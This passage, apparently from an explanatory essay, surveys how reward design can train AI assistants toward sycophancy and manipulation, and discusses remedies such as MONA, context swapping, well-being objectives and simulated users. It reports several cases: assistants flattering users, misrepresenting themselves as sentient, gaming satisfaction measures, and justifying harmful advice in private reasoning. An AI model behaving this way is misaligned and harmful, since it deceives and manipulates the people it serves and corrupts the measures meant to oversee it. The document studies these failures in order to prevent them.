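One remedy is to reward each answer separately, so that an assistant gains nothing from how a user changes afterwards. Companies already know how to do this, and it requires no information about users' later lives. But it assumes that an evaluator can recognise a good answer immediately. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) objects that quick comparisons may miss how people's judgements change once they have acted on an answer. In the session example, flattery is also the better strategy at a horizon of one.

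Training can also favor long-term rewards more than its designers intended. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point but raises its reward in the next round by a full point. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, which means only the current reward should count and the learner should always defect, as learners trained with an ordinary method did.

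The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate had often built up higher rewards, so they were more likely to be copied. Many groups ended up cooperating, although each learner's training still gave no weight to future rewards. This happened more often with larger groups and more frequent copying. A company that tests several versions of an assistant and keeps the one that brings back the most users applies the same kind of selection.

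Even without such selection, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five Q-learning runs. A learner that has just cooperated starts the next round with a bonus, and if it cooperates again, it can mistakenly credit the bonus to its new choice.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Adding the selection step made it accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users changed too, because people left when the recommender showed them things they didn't like. A system can therefore improve its results by driving away the people it serves badly, without changing what anyone wants. Retention figures for a chatbot could likewise rise because people who dislike flattery have stopped using it.

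The researchers proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier actions. It largely worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation. A company could try something similar by giving each user a randomly chosen version of an assistant every day. In SAGE, each user instead keeps the same prompt throughout a cycle. That lets the company see which prompt brings people back, but it also lets a prompt benefit from any dependence it creates. Daily swapping would reduce that benefit, but it would also make it harder to tell which prompt brought people back.

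*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to keep training short-sighted without ignoring the future. An overseer judges each action partly by its expected long-term consequences, and the reward depends only on that judgement, not on what actually happens later. For a chat assistant, a rater might ask whether an answer is likely to serve the user well in a month. The assistant would then get no extra reward if the user really did become easier to please.

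This approach requires the rater to predict what will serve the user, and the MONA paper acknowledges that long or consequential actions are hard to evaluate. It also leaves the rater's own biases in place. An assistant could still learn to give answers that only sound as if they will benefit people in the long run.

### Rewarding long-term satisfaction or well-being

The opposing remedy is to deliberately train over a longer horizon, so that the later harm from flattery counts against it. OpenAI proposed this after the April 2025 update, promising to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* doesn't explain how the company would measure that satisfaction.

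Satisfaction is a risky target because the assistant may have changed the person who reports it. If an assistant reassures Alice until she stops worrying about her diet, a survey will count her contentment as a success. Usage records have a similar problem. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) treats longer interactions and higher total reward as evidence of long-term satisfaction, but someone who can't stop scrolling also has long interactions.

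Rewarding a chatbot for longer conversations might favour romantic messages and false claims of sentience. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations lasted more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages. But a system trained to prolong conversations would learn from the same correlations.

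Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should aim for well-being instead. They want every provider to offer an optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term good. Users could choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them as a coach would. For example, if someone repeatedly asks for reassurance about a possible romance, "they're probably just busy" may be a good answer once. Over several weeks, the same answer can keep the person from facing the truth, but a rater who sees one reply at a time won't penalise it.

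The main technical difficulty is working out which answers contributed to a distant outcome. Someone who sends an assistant 20 messages a day receives 600 answers in a month. If a survey then asks whether they regret a decision, training has to divide credit for that one survey response among all 600 answers and everything else that happened to the person that month.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal. The first, which requires the fewest resources, scores individual replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging someone to consider another person's perspective. This resembles MONA, since the model is trained on one reply at a time but the scoring standard reflects longer-term effects. The second requires more resources and uses a model to predict a conversation's outcome from its early part. The third requires the most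 and compares whole conversations by what happened to people afterwards, such as whether they felt less regret.

All three depend on a sound measure of well-being. Anderson and colleagues recommend follow-ups days or weeks later and established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. These are better than counting visits, but an assistant could get more favorable answers by lowering people's expectations. A person who has given up an ambition may report little regret about it. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes also measuring loss of skill and using such measures as rewards or limits during training. A skills test would be harder to influence this way than a survey, because it doesn't depend on whether people think they have changed for the worse.

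Critics could object that follow-ups are noisy and intrusive, and that a company should not decide what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimise for measures such as retention, which nobody audits and which can also affect people's lives. They would make follow-ups optional, collect as little data as possible, and let users overrule the assistant or leave the mode. These safeguards handle open disagreement better than gradual influence, because a user whose standards have changed may see nothing to overrule.

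Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule, under which a system may influence people only if every version of them would prefer the result to having no system. The rule protects Bob, because his original self would veto the conspiracy theories. But it also stops the AI trainer from coaxing Diana off the couch, because she doesn't want the nudge until after she has exercised. Under this rule, no one has to decide which influence is legitimate, but both kinds are forbidden in cases like these.

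An assistant's stated reasons are also poor evidence that it serves a user's well-being. When Williams and colleagues let one of their manipulative models reason privately before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's good.

### What simulated users get wrong

Following real people for months is slow and expensive, and experiments that might make them dependent raise ethical problems. Simulated users would avoid both problems if they behaved like real ones. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X*. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models without knowing which was which. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each person, based on that person's background and stated values.

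The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real ones. But they picked a given person's favourite only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

The simulated users were also far more sycophantic towards the assistant. An AI grader rated messages from 1 to 10 for excessive praise and agreement, and simulated users averaged 3.41, compared with 1.18 for real people. When a real person became more sycophantic, the assistant's next reply tended to become more sycophantic too, whereas it tended to become less sycophantic when a simulated user did so. Training or testing on these simulated users could therefore miss a feedback loop that makes flattery worse in real conversations.

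Real people's ratings also reward flattery, so they are not a safe substitute. Two of the four models had extra training on preferences from an earlier study. Participants preferred these models' replies, which scored half a point higher for sycophancy than those of the other two. With length and other traits held constant, each additional point of sycophancy went with a rating about 2 points higher out of 100.

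GPT-4o playing a character is a fairly crude simulator, and Kirk and colleagues note that newer ones, trained to imitate real users, are more advanced. But a simulator for long-horizon training must also reproduce how people's trust and wants change over weeks, and there is little data to learn this from. If the user in the session example were so agreeable that they never lost trust, flattery would earn 1.0 every time and would be the highest-scoring strategy at every horizon. A company that relied on such a simulator could extend the horizon to a year and still train its assistant to flatter.
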